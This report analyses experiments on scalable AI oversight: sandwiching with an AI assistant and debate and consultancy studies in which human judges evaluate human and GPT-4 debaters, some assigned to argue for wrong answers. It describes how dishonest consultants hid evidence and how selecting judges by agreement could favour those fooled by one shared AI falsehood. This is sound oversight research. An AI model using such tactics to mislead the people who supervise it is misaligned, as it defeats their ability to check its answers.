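There is now evidence that relying on an AI assistant can make people worse at solving problems alone. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited people on Prolific to solve fraction problems with or without an AI assistant, then gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. In the better controlled of two experiments, people who had used the assistant solved 71% of these three problems, and those who had never had it solved 77%. The drop was concentrated among people who had mainly asked the assistant for answers.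 Liu and colleagues found a similar effect in reading comprehension.

Their participants lost the assistant without warning after a few minutes, so the effect on contractors working through hundreds of questions might be smaller or larger. A six-point drop would account for about a third of the benefit that Bowman and colleagues measured on MMLU, and a smaller share of the benefit on QuALITY. Starting half of each group without the assistant would have shown the effect of the order.

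### What the team achieved

The table gives the share of questions answered correctly. The best automatic method had the model write out its reasoning 20 times and used the version that a second model rated highest. On MMLU, the prompt also included five solved examples.

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone, average | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| People alone, weighted vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
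| Model alone, best automatic method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the assistant, average | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the assistant, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |

The weighted vote combines four people's answers and gives more weight to more confident answers. Each participant chose one of five confidence levels, from 25% to certainty. Bowman and colleagues divided the remaining probability equally among the other three options, then multiplied the four participants' probabilities for each option and chose the option with the highest product.

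On average, the assistant raised individual accuracy by 18 points on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY. Participants answered different questions with and without it, so one set may have been easier, but this is unlikely to explain such large gains. Even if the four participants always got the same questions right and wrong, the standard error on each gain would be only about 6.5 points (own calculation). The ten-point lead over the best automatic method is less certain, since on MMLU it is between two and four standard errors, depending on how much the participants' mistakes overlapped.

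MMLU barely met the requirement that the model know more than the participants. Working alone, the average participant scored exactly as well as the model did when asked directly, and the vote of four unaided people matched the best automatic method. QuALITY met the requirement more clearly, but only because of the time limit.

Voting added nine points for unaided people on MMLU but less than three once they had the assistant. On QuALITY, it added one point without the assistant and nine with it. Voting helps most when people make different mistakes. The MMLU participants probably knew different things but shared the assistant's errors once they relied on it. On QuALITY, they may have looked up different parts of the story and so made different mistakes.

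Participants became much more confident with the assistant, which was only partly justified. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, slightly above their accuracy, and the calibration error doubled from 6 to 12 points. The combined vote reached the highest possible confidence on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, but was right on only 81% of those. On QuALITY, the individual calibration error fell from 17 to 7 points. Participants had no financial reason to report their confidence honestly and were told only that a confident wrong answer was much worse than an uncertain one.

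### The two participants who did too well

The averages exclude one person from each group. In the MMLU group, that person got 84% right unaided, while the other four averaged 57%. In the QuALITY group, the figures were 89% and 49%. These gaps are too large to be luck, because the standard error on a score from 100 questions is at most five points. Bowman and colleagues could not fully rule out cheating, but their other dealings with the two suggested that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

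They excluded these two participants because each had scored higher alone than the model's best result. A sandwiching experiment needs people who lack some knowledge or skill that the model can provide, and these two apparently didn't lack it. The reason is sound, but the exclusion changes the baseline. With all five included, average unaided accuracy is about 63% on MMLU and 57% on QuALITY (own calculation).

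The published results omit the two excluded participants' scores with the assistant, so the effect of excluding them on the measured benefit is unknown. If the assistant made no difference to them, including them would lower the average gain from 18 to about 15 points on MMLU and from 28 to about 23 on QuALITY, so the exclusion did not create the benefit.

Removing two of the ten contractors, who did not fit the design, prevents the study from showing what happens when people work with an assistant that is worse than they are. The assistant might help them with the few questions they can't answer, or it might talk them out of correct answers. Bowman and colleagues concede that the removal made it harder to see cases where the assistant does not help at all. The study also cannot show how well an unselected group of such contractors would do.

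Another weakness was that Bowman and colleagues identified the high scorers from the same unaided answers they used as the baseline, so removing these people automatically lowered the baseline. A test on separate questions before the experiment could have identified them without this effect.

### Answering what they knew and deferring on the rest

Recchia and colleagues later concluded that participants' own knowledge had probably contributed to this experiment's success. They analysed transcripts from the assisted condition and from a repeat of the experiment that Bowman's team had run with a stronger model. Their MMLU analysis of the original experiment covers 399 questions, and four participants answering 100 each would produce 400, so it seems to leave out the high scorer too.

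Longer conversations on MMLU were less likely to end in a correct answer, the opposite of what one might expect if careful questioning had produced the good results. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. They did best when they sent no messages, and worse when they had reset the conversation at least once. The repeat with the stronger model showed the same pattern, with 3.6 messages for right answers and 5.8 for wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues found no relationship between conversation length and accuracy on QuALITY in either experiment.

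They suggest that MMLU participants answered the questions they knew and otherwise accepted the assistant's answer. A participant and the assistant can score higher together than either would alone this way, even if the participant never notices a mistake by the assistant.

Simple arithmetic can be used to estimate how much accepting the assistant's answers could raise accuracy. Suppose a participant knows a share *k* of the answers and, when working alone, guesses among four options on the rest. Unaided accuracy is then *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. If the participant accepts the assistant's answer on the rest, and the assistant is right with probability *m*, accuracy becomes *k* + (1 − *k*)*m*. The table sets *m* to 57.2%, the model's score when asked directly. The last two columns are this report's own calculations.

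| Judge | Right alone | Answers known | Right with deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues' Mechanical Turk workers | 34.5% | 13% | 63% |
| The four contractors in the average | 57.2% | 43% | 76% |
| The excluded contractor | 84% | 79% | 91% |

The four contractors scored 75.4% with the assistant, almost exactly what deference predicts. The match is partly a coincidence, because the model probably does worse on questions that people don't know, while good prompting could make it do better. Still, the contractors could have reached their score without catching any of the assistant's errors. The Mechanical Turk workers would have scored 63% with the same strategy, below the best automatic method. So the apparent advantage of people and model together over the model alone could have depended on whom Surge recruited.

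The transcripts do not prove that participants deferred to the assistant. They made more mistakes after longer conversations, but hard questions probably lead to both, so this pattern would appear even if questioning the assistant helped. Their high accuracy when they sent no messages is good evidence that they were answering from what they already knew. The number of messages is weaker evidence of deference, because it does not show whether the final answer was the assistant's. Participants' notes describe a good deal of checking, such as asking for definitions before showing the assistant the question, so that it could not lead them towards a wrong answer. Recchia and colleagues claim only that the strategy may explain some of the gain.

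The evidence that people checked the assistant's work is better on QuALITY. They could not have known the answers in advance, and they scored 76.8%, when accepting the assistant's answers would have given them between 59% and 67%. Several described asking for a quotation that contained the answer and then searching the passage to confirm it was there. They could also have skimmed the passage first and asked the assistant only when that failed. By the same arithmetic, this would have given them about 72%, though it would have left little of the five minutes for the assistant.

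Later studies with larger groups give some support to the idea that people mostly defer to the model. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, recruited more than 420 people on Prolific and compared them with a newer model, GPT-5-mini, on questions that included the hard part of QuALITY. On questions where the model was least confident, seeing its two most likely answers with explanations raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, which was not statistically significant. Without help, people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of all questions, so people could add little to the model's answers.

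*ChatBench* suggests another possible reason for the contractors' success. Its Prolific participants answered three questions alone and then nine with a chatbot. When they used GPT-4o for mathematics, they did better than people alone but worse than the model alone. *ChatBench* also examined conversations in which people ended up with a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always got right when given the full text. The model had given them the correct answer in only 36% of these conversations. It often failed to do so because they had asked a different question or left out information. The contractors also had to put the questions to the assistant themselves, but they had detailed advice and 100 practice questions, with the answer shown each time. Their lead over the model may therefore come partly from skill at asking questions, as well as from what they knew.

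People who know almost none of the answers are more informative than well-read contractors in an experiment meant to test how well people check a model's answers. If they only defer to the model, they will score about as well as it does, so a clear lead over it would have to come from better questioning or from catching its mistakes. Recchia and colleagues chose specialised questions for their own experiments partly for this reason. Excluding the highest scorer among the MMLU participants is not enough, because the other four still knew roughly two answers in five.

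## Competitive debaters hired to debate and judge for months

Michael and colleagues hid the text from their judges, which let them hire able ones. They employed competitive debaters from New York University for months, both to debate and to judge. A team at the AI company OpenAI had run a smaller set of debates in late 2019 and 2020 and had trouble finding reliable judges.

### OpenAI's debates about physics puzzles

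The OpenAI team took most of its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but are easy to get wrong. In one puzzle, the reader has to work out whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. Only the debaters understood the physics.

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues first planned to show written debates to large numbers of Mechanical Turk workers, according to *Writeup*. They meant to compare the workers' accuracy after a debate with their accuracy before any help, and with their accuracy after a single explanation that could be right or wrong, much as in consultancy. They dropped the plan partly because the workers rushed through the tasks, even when the team had screened for clever workers.

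Barnes and colleagues switched to judges who could question the debaters, but the results were still unreliable, even with very clever and motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended to misunderstand them, and steered the discussion away from the weak parts of their case. The team concluded that the problem was the debate rules. From then on, they mostly tested new rules on themselves and a few contractors, aiming for judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

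The team later recruited judges through Positly, another platform for online participants, and again got poor judgments. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano attribute this at least partly to inattention and weak critical reasoning. They wrote a short screening test that required judges to get all five critical reasoning questions right and at least one question wrong on an easy physics quiz. The quiz kept out people who might be able to solve the puzzles without the debate. Few later studies screened judges so directly for both careful reasoning and a lack of subject knowledge.

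*Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* (Barnes, August 2020) advertised for debaters. The team offered $30 an hour to people willing to train as honest debaters, ideally for at least five hours a week over two months or more. For the dishonest side, it wanted people who knew physics, were skilled at argument and deception, and believed that a dishonest strategy should win. It did not offer them money, but Barnes asked to hear from anyone who would take part only for pay or prizes. The judges were selected from Mechanical Turk workers and had five minutes to judge the final round, so nearly all of the planned training was for the debaters.

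Barnes and Christiano eventually ran into a problem that had little to do with who was judging. In the footbridge example, suppose the debater blaming the crowd presents a forty-step calculation with one wrong step. The other debater knows the conclusion is false but can't find the error. The judge sees a long argument in which every step anyone checks looks fine, so a careful judge can do no better than a careless one. Michael and colleagues, whose debaters could settle many points by quoting from a story, did not find such arguments to be a significant problem.

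### Nineteen people in both roles

Michael and colleagues recruited 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team, each with at least a year of competitive debating. According to a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, they made up half the debate team. The other participants were six members of the research team, three of whom had debated competitively, and a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning and argumentation for six years. The university employed all 19 while the experiment ran, from February to August 2023.

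Bowman (2023) told a workshop in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* that law students would also have suited the work, but that the debaters were easy to hire and excited about it. They came in for several hours a week over several months. Michael and colleagues describe no entrance test, so they selected people for their experience of arguing, whereas Parrish and colleagues had tested their judges' reading.

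Everyone debated as well as judged. A judge who has had to defend wrong answers presumably knows which tricks to watch for. Parrish and colleagues' judges had no such experience because separate writers supplied their arguments. The drawback of a small group is that people get to know each other. The software hid participants' names until the debate was over and everyone had filled in a feedback form, in which they guessed who the others had been. Some of them must have recognised a colleague's style, but the judge could not have used this to work out who was lying, because the software assigned the answers at random.

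### What the judge saw and did

The judge first read the question and its two possible answers and gave a probability for each. The debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time, then took turns. Each turn could be up to 750 characters long, including up to 250 characters of quotations from the story. The software confirmed that quotations were genuine, highlighted them, and listed them in story order next to the debate. It also held back each debater's turn until both were ready, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write and the delay would have revealed which debater was dishonest.

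After each round, the judge could question the debaters, ask for particular passages, or tell one side what it needed to prove. The judge also gave new probabilities, which the debaters could see, and decided whether to continue. There was no time limit. A single round could reveal at most 1.8% of an average-length story, and the human debates revealed 3.5% on average. Nobody judged two questions about the same story.

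One published debate asks why Pashkov, a Russian agent in a spy story, sold small arms to some Cubans. The right answer is that he wanted to use them as scapegoats, and the wrong one is that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. The judge started at even odds, then overlooked the arms mentioned in the honest debater's evidence and moved to 70% for the wrong answer. On the next turn, the judge admitted the mistake, asked both sides for more quotations and moved to 60% for the right answer. The judge finished 99% sure of the right answer, after noticing that all of the honest debater's evidence came later in the story than the opponent's and that the opponent had not disputed any of it. A judge who questioned a human consultant about the same story got it wrong.

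The judge in this debate asked for a missing passage and held a debater's silence against them, among other things that Parrish and colleagues' judges had no chance to do. Debate team members do this sort of thing regularly, so it's hard to say how well people without debate experience would have used the same freedom.

### Pilots, feedback forms and sessions on lost debates

Michael and colleagues ran pilots in the autumn of 2022, first among themselves and then with members of the debate team. In some of these, the judge could not intervene and the debaters argued until both agreed to stop. Judges were left with basic confusions, and many debates ended too soon because honest debaters overestimated how convincing they had been. The researchers therefore let the judge ask questions and decide when to end the debate.

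During the main experiment, everyone learned the correct answer as soon as a debate ended, much as Bowman and colleagues' contractors had after each question. Michael and colleagues wanted to know how debate works once people are good at it, and with so few debates, people had to learn quickly. They note that such feedback might not be available when an AI system is in real use.

On the forms, judges explained why they had been right or wrong and assessed how compelling each side's evidence was, how well the debaters had answered each other, and how sound their own reasoning looked in hindsight. The debaters also rated the judge's reasoning, so a judge could learn that a correct answer had rested on a bad argument.

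The researchers also held regular group sessions about debates that had gone wrong, once everyone had finished with the stories concerned. These sessions produced a good deal of practical advice for judges facing a single consultant:

- Demand plenty of evidence, since there is no opponent to supply the other side's.
- Tell the consultant your own theory of why the other answer might be right. The consultant will look harder for evidence against it, which gives lies more chances to come out.
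- Ask for the text around particular quotations, or for passages picked at random from parts of the story the consultant has avoided.
- Do not trust consultants merely because they answer your questions.

Consultants also got advice. When a judge asked a dishonest consultant for evidence supporting the other answer, the consultant could claim that the story contained none, or appear to cooperate to avoid suspicion. The sessions therefore trained both dishonest consultants and judges, so their net effect could have been to raise or lower accuracy in consultancy.

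The regular sessions probably did little to improve human debate, because they started after the participants already had a lot of experience with it and mostly covered consultancy and AI debaters. The practice, the immediate answers and the forms are more likely to have improved judging in debates, but Michael and colleagues do not break accuracy down by month, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

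Under the original debate proposal, judges should vote against any debater caught in a lie. Michael and colleagues left this rule out because honest debaters sometimes misread the story. They told judges only to work out which answer the question's writer had marked as correct. Judges still came to rule heavily against anyone they caught in an obvious lie, though at least one honest debater thought it worthwhile to lie on purpose.

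### A leaderboard in place of a bonus

Michael and colleagues paid judges by the hour regardless of their score, and their account of the incentives does not include the rate. They rewarded accuracy with a leaderboard that ranked judges by their average score over all their debates. Honest and dishonest debaters had separate leaderboards. Bowman summed up the rewards as "cookies and praise".

The judge's score for a debate was

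score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The best possible score is 0. A judge who says 90% scores −0.15 if right and −3.32 if wrong, and one who says 99% scores −0.01 or −6.64. This is a proper scoring rule, and it punishes confident mistakes much more heavily than the cash bonuses in the second debate study of 2022 did, where the largest penalty was equal to or slightly more than the largest reward.

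A well-calibrated judge who is 90% sure has an expected score of 0.9 × log₂(0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1), or about −0.469. At 92%, the expected score is about −0.402. Moving from 90% to 92% therefore adds about 0.067, which is more than the 0.05 charge for the round. Michael and colleagues chose the charge with this case in mind, hoping that judges would continue until they were very confident or saw no point in going on.

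The table shows the confidence a judge would need to reach for another round to pay for itself, on the same assumptions (own calculations).

| Confidence now | Expected score now | Confidence that repays one more round |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 | 63% |
| 70% | −0.88 | 74% |
| 90% | −0.47 | 91.5% |
| 99% | −0.08 | 99.7% |

The example makes continuing look slightly more attractive than it is. A judge who is honestly 90% sure cannot count on becoming 92% sure, because the next round may lower their confidence instead. Suppose the round would raise it to 95% three times out of four and lower it to 75% the rest of the time. The average is still 90%, as it should be. The round is then worth about 0.051 (own calculation), barely more than the penalty for taking it.

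### Judges who stopped too early

Judges decided after a single round, before either side could answer the other, in a quarter of the human debates they got wrong. In another 8%, they changed their minds and ended the debate at once, so neither side could respond to their new reasoning. These figures would be more informative alongside the share of correct judgments made after one round, since some questions may have been easy enough to settle that quickly.

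Michael and colleagues suggest that another round required time and effort from the judges that the score did not include. The judges were paid by the hour, so they did not lose money by continuing, but they may have grown impatient. Participants could take their turns whenever they liked, although the researchers also set aside times each week for debating. In the spy debate, the judge mentions being distracted "last week", so another round could evidently mean returning to a half-forgotten story days later.

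Overconfidence probably contributed too. The scoring rule encourages judges to report their beliefs honestly but doesn't ensure that those beliefs are accurate. When judges of human debates were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time. A judge who is 98% sure expects to score about −0.14, and so expects little gain from another round. If judges like this are right only 88% of the time, they average about −0.70 (own calculation) and would gain much more from further checking than they expect.

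Michael and colleagues propose either making judges wait for one more round after the opening statements or after changing their minds, or increasing the reward for being right. The extra round would work even on judges who don't realise they're overconfident.

### Results with human and GPT-4 debaters

The researchers added two comparisons during the experiment: consultancy in June and, in July, debates and consultancies with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model. People judged in every condition. Consultants could write and quote twice as much per turn as a debater, so debate and consultancy rounds contained the same amount of text.

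| Condition | Sessions | Judges right | Average rounds | Average score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 | 11 points |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 | 17 points |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 | 16 points |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 | 17 points |

Some of the questions were flawed, so even perfect judges would not have reached 100% accuracy. Michael and colleagues estimate from the debaters' ratings of the official answers that about 92.5% was attainable.

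A judge who immediately reported 50% and stopped would have scored exactly −1. The average judge beat this only in human debate. The penalty for extra rounds explains part of the shortfall in the other three conditions, but without it their averages would still have been close to −1 (own calculation). Overconfidence again explains why judges who were right three quarters of the time scored no better than if they had always reported 50%. Before any penalty, someone who is right 74% of the time averages −0.83 by always reporting 74%, but −1.18 by always reporting 95% (own calculation). All four conditions improved accuracy, but only human debate helped if a supervisor has to act on the judges' stated confidence.

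Human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time when they defended the wrong answer. If half of the consultants were honest, judges must have been right about 88% of the time with the honest ones (own calculation), so most of the judges' mistakes came from believing dishonest consultants.

GPT-4 showed the opposite pattern. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that a clumsy lie strongly hints at the right answer, whereas a weak but honest adviser never quite removes the judge's doubts. The feedback sessions may also have helped judges catch GPT-4's lies, because they taught judges to ask it for a summary of the whole story and to ask about the other answer. The summary could reveal the correct answer because GPT-4 was trained to be helpful, and its replies about the other answer often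 showed that it was lying.

GPT-4 was a poor debater in other ways. In debates it quoted 127 characters of new text per round out of a possible 500, while the human debaters quoted 362. About a third of what it quoted had already appeared in the same debate. Judges gave it 1.6 out of 5 for how well it answered its opponent, compared with 2.5 for the human debaters.

Michael and colleagues read the four accuracy figures as a sign that skilled debaters make debate work better and consultancy work worse. This fits the theory, but the figures support it only weakly. Neither GPT-4 condition differed significantly from either human condition, and GPT-4 differed from the students in much more than skill.

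### Good judges and lucky ones

The two best judges judged 36 human debates between them and got every one right, and the better half of the judges were each right at least 90% of the time. Some of the difference between judges is luck. If the top two judged 18 debates each, a judge of average ability would have had about a 5% chance of a perfect record (own calculation), so one or two perfect records among 19 participants would not be very surprising.

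Michael and colleagues fitted a statistical model that separates lasting differences between judges from chance. In human debate, it estimates a typical judge's accuracy at about 86%, with most judges between roughly 79% and 90% (own calculation from the published estimates). The gap between judges was moderate in human debate but much larger in consultancy with GPT-4, where the same calculation gives a range from about 52% to 97%. That estimate is very rough because it rests on only 76 sessions, but a wide gap would make sense if some judges had learned how to trip up a language model and others had not.

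### Where the mistakes came from

The researchers read all of the human debates and consultancies that judges got wrong, and labelled each with one or more causes. The percentages they report correspond to 24 debates and 25 consultancies (own calculation).

| Cause | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side failed to use important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
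| Dishonest side played on a false intuition of the judge's | 29% | 24% |
| Judge decided after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Honest side did not respond to the other debater | 21% | 0% |
| Judge misread the question | 17% | 4% |
| Question or official answer was faulty | 13% | 4% |
| Judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | not applicable | 52% |

Michael and colleagues find this encouraging because most of the mistakes in debates look avoidable, since judges can learn to pay attention and honest debaters can learn to use their evidence. The typical mistake in consultancy seems harder to fix, because the judge has to ask about a passage without knowing it exists, and a more skilled consultant would hide it better.

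The counts are small, and several of the labelers had judged or argued in the experiment and knew which method they expected to win. Deciding that a judge "missed a clear argument" is also easier once you know the answer. Still, the difference in hidden evidence is large and easy to explain, since a debater can quote whatever the opponent leaves out.

If the conclusion is right, the 84% accuracy depends heavily on who was judging. Trained debaters with months of practice still missed clear arguments in about nine debates, so less careful people would presumably miss more. In an online discussion of the results, one of the researchers guessed that more careful judges could reach at least 90%. Bowman found the result partly reassuring, but he worried that judges still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6 or 7% of the questions after a long and intensive effort, and he saw no easy way to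 make the method much more reliable.

### How solid the ten-point difference is

All of the study's authors except Bowman debated and judged. They knew what result they hoped for, and judges can always tell when they are judging a debate. The two judges with perfect records were Michael and another author, as they mentioned in the same discussion. Excluding their 36 debates lowers judge accuracy from 84% to 80% (own calculation).

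Hired judges alone therefore did not reach the headline figure. The advantage over consultancy does not necessarily shrink by four points, though, because the same two people also judged consultancies, less successfully, and a fair comparison would exclude those judgments too. Their separate scores are not published.

The timing is harder to correct for. Debates ran from February and consultancies only from June, and people left and joined between the spring and the summer. By June, the judges had months of general practice, which should have helped them in consultancy. But they were new to consultancy, in which a judge questions one adviser with no opponent to help. Comparing the consultancies only with debates held from June onwards would have removed much of this uncertainty.

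The statistical evidence also drew criticism. habryka (2023), in *Debate helps supervise human experts [Paper]* posted a link to the study on an online forum, where one commenter argued that the headline result amounted to very little. The p-value was 0.04, meaning that if debate and consultancy were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 4% of the time. The commenter pointed out that only one pair of the four conditions differed significantly in accuracy. Four conditions make six pairs, and the usual strict correction for testing six would require a p-value below about 0.008.

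Michael replied that the team had made no correction because it had expected a difference between human debate and human consultancy and had treated that as the main comparison. This defence is reasonable, but it would be stronger if the team had fixed the comparison at the start, and it did not develop consultancy until four months into the main experiment. Michael also said that he would have liked more data, but each human debate took about two hours of people's time in total, so the 154 debates alone took roughly 300 hours.

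The result is fragile even without a correction, because the p-value would have risen to about 0.06 if judges had got one more debate wrong (own calculation). The data are compatible with a true advantage for debate of between about zero and 21 points.

The researchers address the worry about changing staff mainly with a model that adjusts for each judge's ability and lets a judge be better at one method than at another. The difference between human debate and human consultancy remains, with a p-value of 0.0487. In the model, a typical judge is right about 86% of the time in debate and 75% in consultancy (own calculation), almost the same difference as in the raw figures. The researchers' own strong judging was therefore probably not the only cause of the difference. The model doesn't adjust for who was arguing or for the date, so a group of especially persuasive consultants in the summer,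 for instance, would still make consultancy look worse than it is.

Michael and colleagues also checked whether a few easy or hard stories could have driven the results. If so, judgments about the same story would have tended to be right or wrong together. The researchers found little sign of this.

The evidence that debate saves judges effort is much stronger. Human debates took 2.7 rounds on average, compared with 4.0 for consultancies (p < 0.0001). Debates were 68% as long as consultancies overall, and judges were at least as accurate after them. Some of the saving came from judges who stopped too soon, but even with their mistakes included, human debate had the highest accuracy and the best average score of the four conditions.

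## Platform-recruited judges reading debates between language models

In Michael and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 argued clumsily and often revealed when it was lying. For *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got stronger arguments from language models and hired judges through an online platform. With no human debaters to pay or wait for, the team collected 6,476 human judgments, compared with 413 in the earlier study.

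The questions again came from QuALITY, and the judges could not see the stories. In the main test, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo played every debater and consultant. It wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another copy of the model, which also could not see the story, picked the most persuasive one. Debates lasted three rounds, and each side could write up to 150 words per round. Consultants had 300 words per round, so both methods produced about the same amount of text. The software marked quotations green if they matched the story and yellow if they did not.

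Khan and colleagues kept a question only if every annotator who read the whole story answered it correctly and found it clear, and fewer than half of the timed annotators got it right. They also checked each question themselves. Faulty questions had lowered the accuracy of Michael and colleagues' judges by several percentage points, so cleaner questions may explain part of any improvement on those judges' 84%.

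### Recruitment, training and pay

The platform, Pareto, finds annotators through referrals. Khan and colleagues asked for fluent English speakers with strong general reasoning, and relied on the referrals and Pareto's vetting to identify them. Thirty people started, and they earned $35 an hour for all their time, including training, about twice what QuALITY's timed annotators had made. The study reports no bonus for right answers. It prints the model judges' prompts in full but doesn't reproduce the human judges' instructions.

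In the first week, the annotators judged 24 easy questions about articles from the online magazine Slate and saw the correct answer after each one. In the second week, they judged 24 hard questions about science fiction stories, and from then on they no longer saw the correct answers, which is closer to real supervision. The contractors in Bowman and colleagues' study and the students in Michael and colleagues' study had seen the answer every time.

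During training, the software also showed a score based on a quadratic rule, which is a proper scoring rule. In its simplest form, a judge who gives probability *p* to the correct answer loses (1 − *p*)² points. Someone who is 70% sure and reports 70% expects to lose 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 points. Reporting 95% would raise the expected loss to about 0.27. Many annotators nevertheless thought they would score well by always reporting the highest possible confidence. Khan and colleagues removed the score, told the judges to aim for good calibration, and paid them to spend one to two hours on a calibration game from the forecasting site Metaculus.

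### Selecting judges by agreement

After the second week, Khan and colleagues dropped nine of the 30 annotators. They compared each person's answers with the consensus and removed the quarter who agreed with it least. Annotators also had to explain each answer in writing, and the researchers removed anyone whose explanations they rated low. A quarter of 30 is seven or eight, so they removed only one or two people for their explanations alone (own calculation).

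The researchers had the correct answers but chose not to use them, because a real supervisor wouldn't have the answers to hard questions. It matters in practice whether agreement identifies the same people as an answer key would.

Suppose the majority is right on a share *q* of the questions, and a judge has accuracy *a* whether or not the majority is right. The judge then agrees with the majority on a share *aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*) of the questions. If *q* is 95%, a judge with 90% accuracy agrees with the majority 86% of the time and one with 70% accuracy agrees 68% of the time, so the better judge is easy to identify. If *q* is 60%, they agree 58% and 54% of the time, and chance variation over 24 questions would be much larger than the difference. If the majority is usually wrong, the better judge agrees with it less often and is more likely to be dropped.

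Selecting annotators by agreement worked well here. Khan and colleagues later found that ranking them by accuracy gave nearly the same order as ranking them by agreement. One reason may be that each judge read a separately generated transcript, and consultants were randomly assigned an answer to defend each time, so a single misleading argument could not fool every judge at once. If an AI system gave all its judges the same persuasive falsehood, selection by agreement would favour those who believed it.

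Agreement can also be high among people who are often wrong. In *Lessons Learned from Crowdsourcing Complex Engineering Tasks*, an expert and several groups of workers assessed the same simulations of fluid flow. One group of crowdworkers matched the expert 78% of the time and their own group's majority 83% of the time. Graduate students at one university matched the expert only 68% of the time but their own majority 82% of the time. The figures are rough because few students finished the work, but the two groups had nearly the same level of internal agreement despite a ten-point difference in accuracy.

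### Five weeks of trials before the test

Between the screening and the main test, the judges answered seven batches of questions over five weeks, starting in November 2023. Khan and colleagues used the resulting 2,362 judgments to try out different models, prompts and argument lengths. The main test began on 20 December and produced 953 judgments. Each judge had four weeks to answer 47 questions. In January, the judges answered some questions without a transcript and judged some weaker debaters.

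The average judge had therefore answered about 160 questions before the test but received feedback on only 24 of them (own calculation), so judges had few chances to learn from their mistakes.

Khan and colleagues report that their Pareto judges spent over a thousand hours in total, which is more than nine minutes per judgment (own calculation). Parrish and colleagues' Mechanical Turk judges had spent about a minute on each. The Pareto judges were paid by the hour, so they lost no pay by reading slowly, and having to write an explanation each time probably discouraged random clicking, though the study did not test either effect.

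Sixteen of the 21 judges filled in a feedback form partway through the trials. Twelve found debates easier to judge than consultancies, and 13 said they relied mostly on the quotations. None said they usually made up their minds after the first round, though some of Michael and colleagues' judges had. Khan and colleagues had fixed the number of rounds at three partly to prevent such early decisions.

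### Static and interactive debates

Judges saw static and interactive versions of both debate and consultancy. In a static debate, they read a finished transcript and chose an answer. In an interactive debate, they could write to the debaters after the first and second rounds, then wait 30 to 60 seconds for the next arguments. Interactive consultancy worked the same way. In static consultancy, GPT-4-Turbo asked the consultant questions and the human judge read the exchange afterwards.

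The table gives judge accuracy for people and for GPT-4-Turbo. The figure for people who could read the whole story comes from QuALITY's own annotators.

| Judge had | People | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and answers | 60% | 48% |
| A consultancy | 76–78% | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 76% |
| The whole story | 89% | 92.5% |

People were significantly more accurate with debate than with consultancy in both the static (p = 0.001) and interactive (p = 0.048) versions. With the two versions combined, the difference is about four standard errors if every judgment is independent (own calculation). The judgments are not fully independent, because the same 21 people judged the same 47 questions, but the evidence is still much stronger than Michael and colleagues'. Debate also beat consultancy in every trial batch that compared them, and accuracy in static debates stayed between 86%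 and 92% throughout.

The 60% for unaided judges is less certain because it comes from only 24 questions, none of which were in the main test. A few lucky guesses could easily shift it by several points, but not by 28 points.

Judges were exactly as accurate in static debates as in interactive ones. This surprised Khan and colleagues, who had expected judges to steer the debate towards whatever they were unsure about. If questioning adds nothing, a study can hire careful readers without also looking for good cross-examiners. But the Pareto judges could intervene only twice, so the result doesn't show that the students in Michael and colleagues' study gained nothing from their questions.

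### Two figures for consultancy

Khan and colleagues report that human judges were 78% accurate in consultancy, but they have also reported 76%. Judges chose the wrong answer in 22% of consultancies, which is consistent with 78%. The 76% figure is probably lower because the consultants did not defend the wrong answer exactly half of the time.

The software decided by chance, separately for each session, which answer the consultant would defend. An exact split for each judge would have given something away, because a judge who had agreed with the first few consultants would have had reason to doubt the next ones. To correct for any imbalance, Khan and colleagues calculated accuracy separately for consultants defending right and wrong answers, then averaged the two figures. The raw share of correct judgments exceeds this average by

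(½ − *w*)(*a*₁ − *a*₂)

where *w* is the share of consultants who defended the wrong answer, *a*₁ is the judges' accuracy with consultants who were right, and *a*₂ is their accuracy with those who were wrong.

As an invented example, suppose judges were right 92% of the time with honest consultants and 60% of the time with dishonest ones. The average of the two rates is 76%, but if only 44% of the consultants were dishonest, the raw figure is 78%. These rates reproduce the roughly 104 mistakes that judges made in consultancies (own calculation). An imbalance that large would be slightly unusual in about 470 sessions, and rounding may explain part of the gap between 76% and 78%. The 76% is the better figure to compare with other studies because it corrects for the imbalance.

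### Confidence and differences between judges

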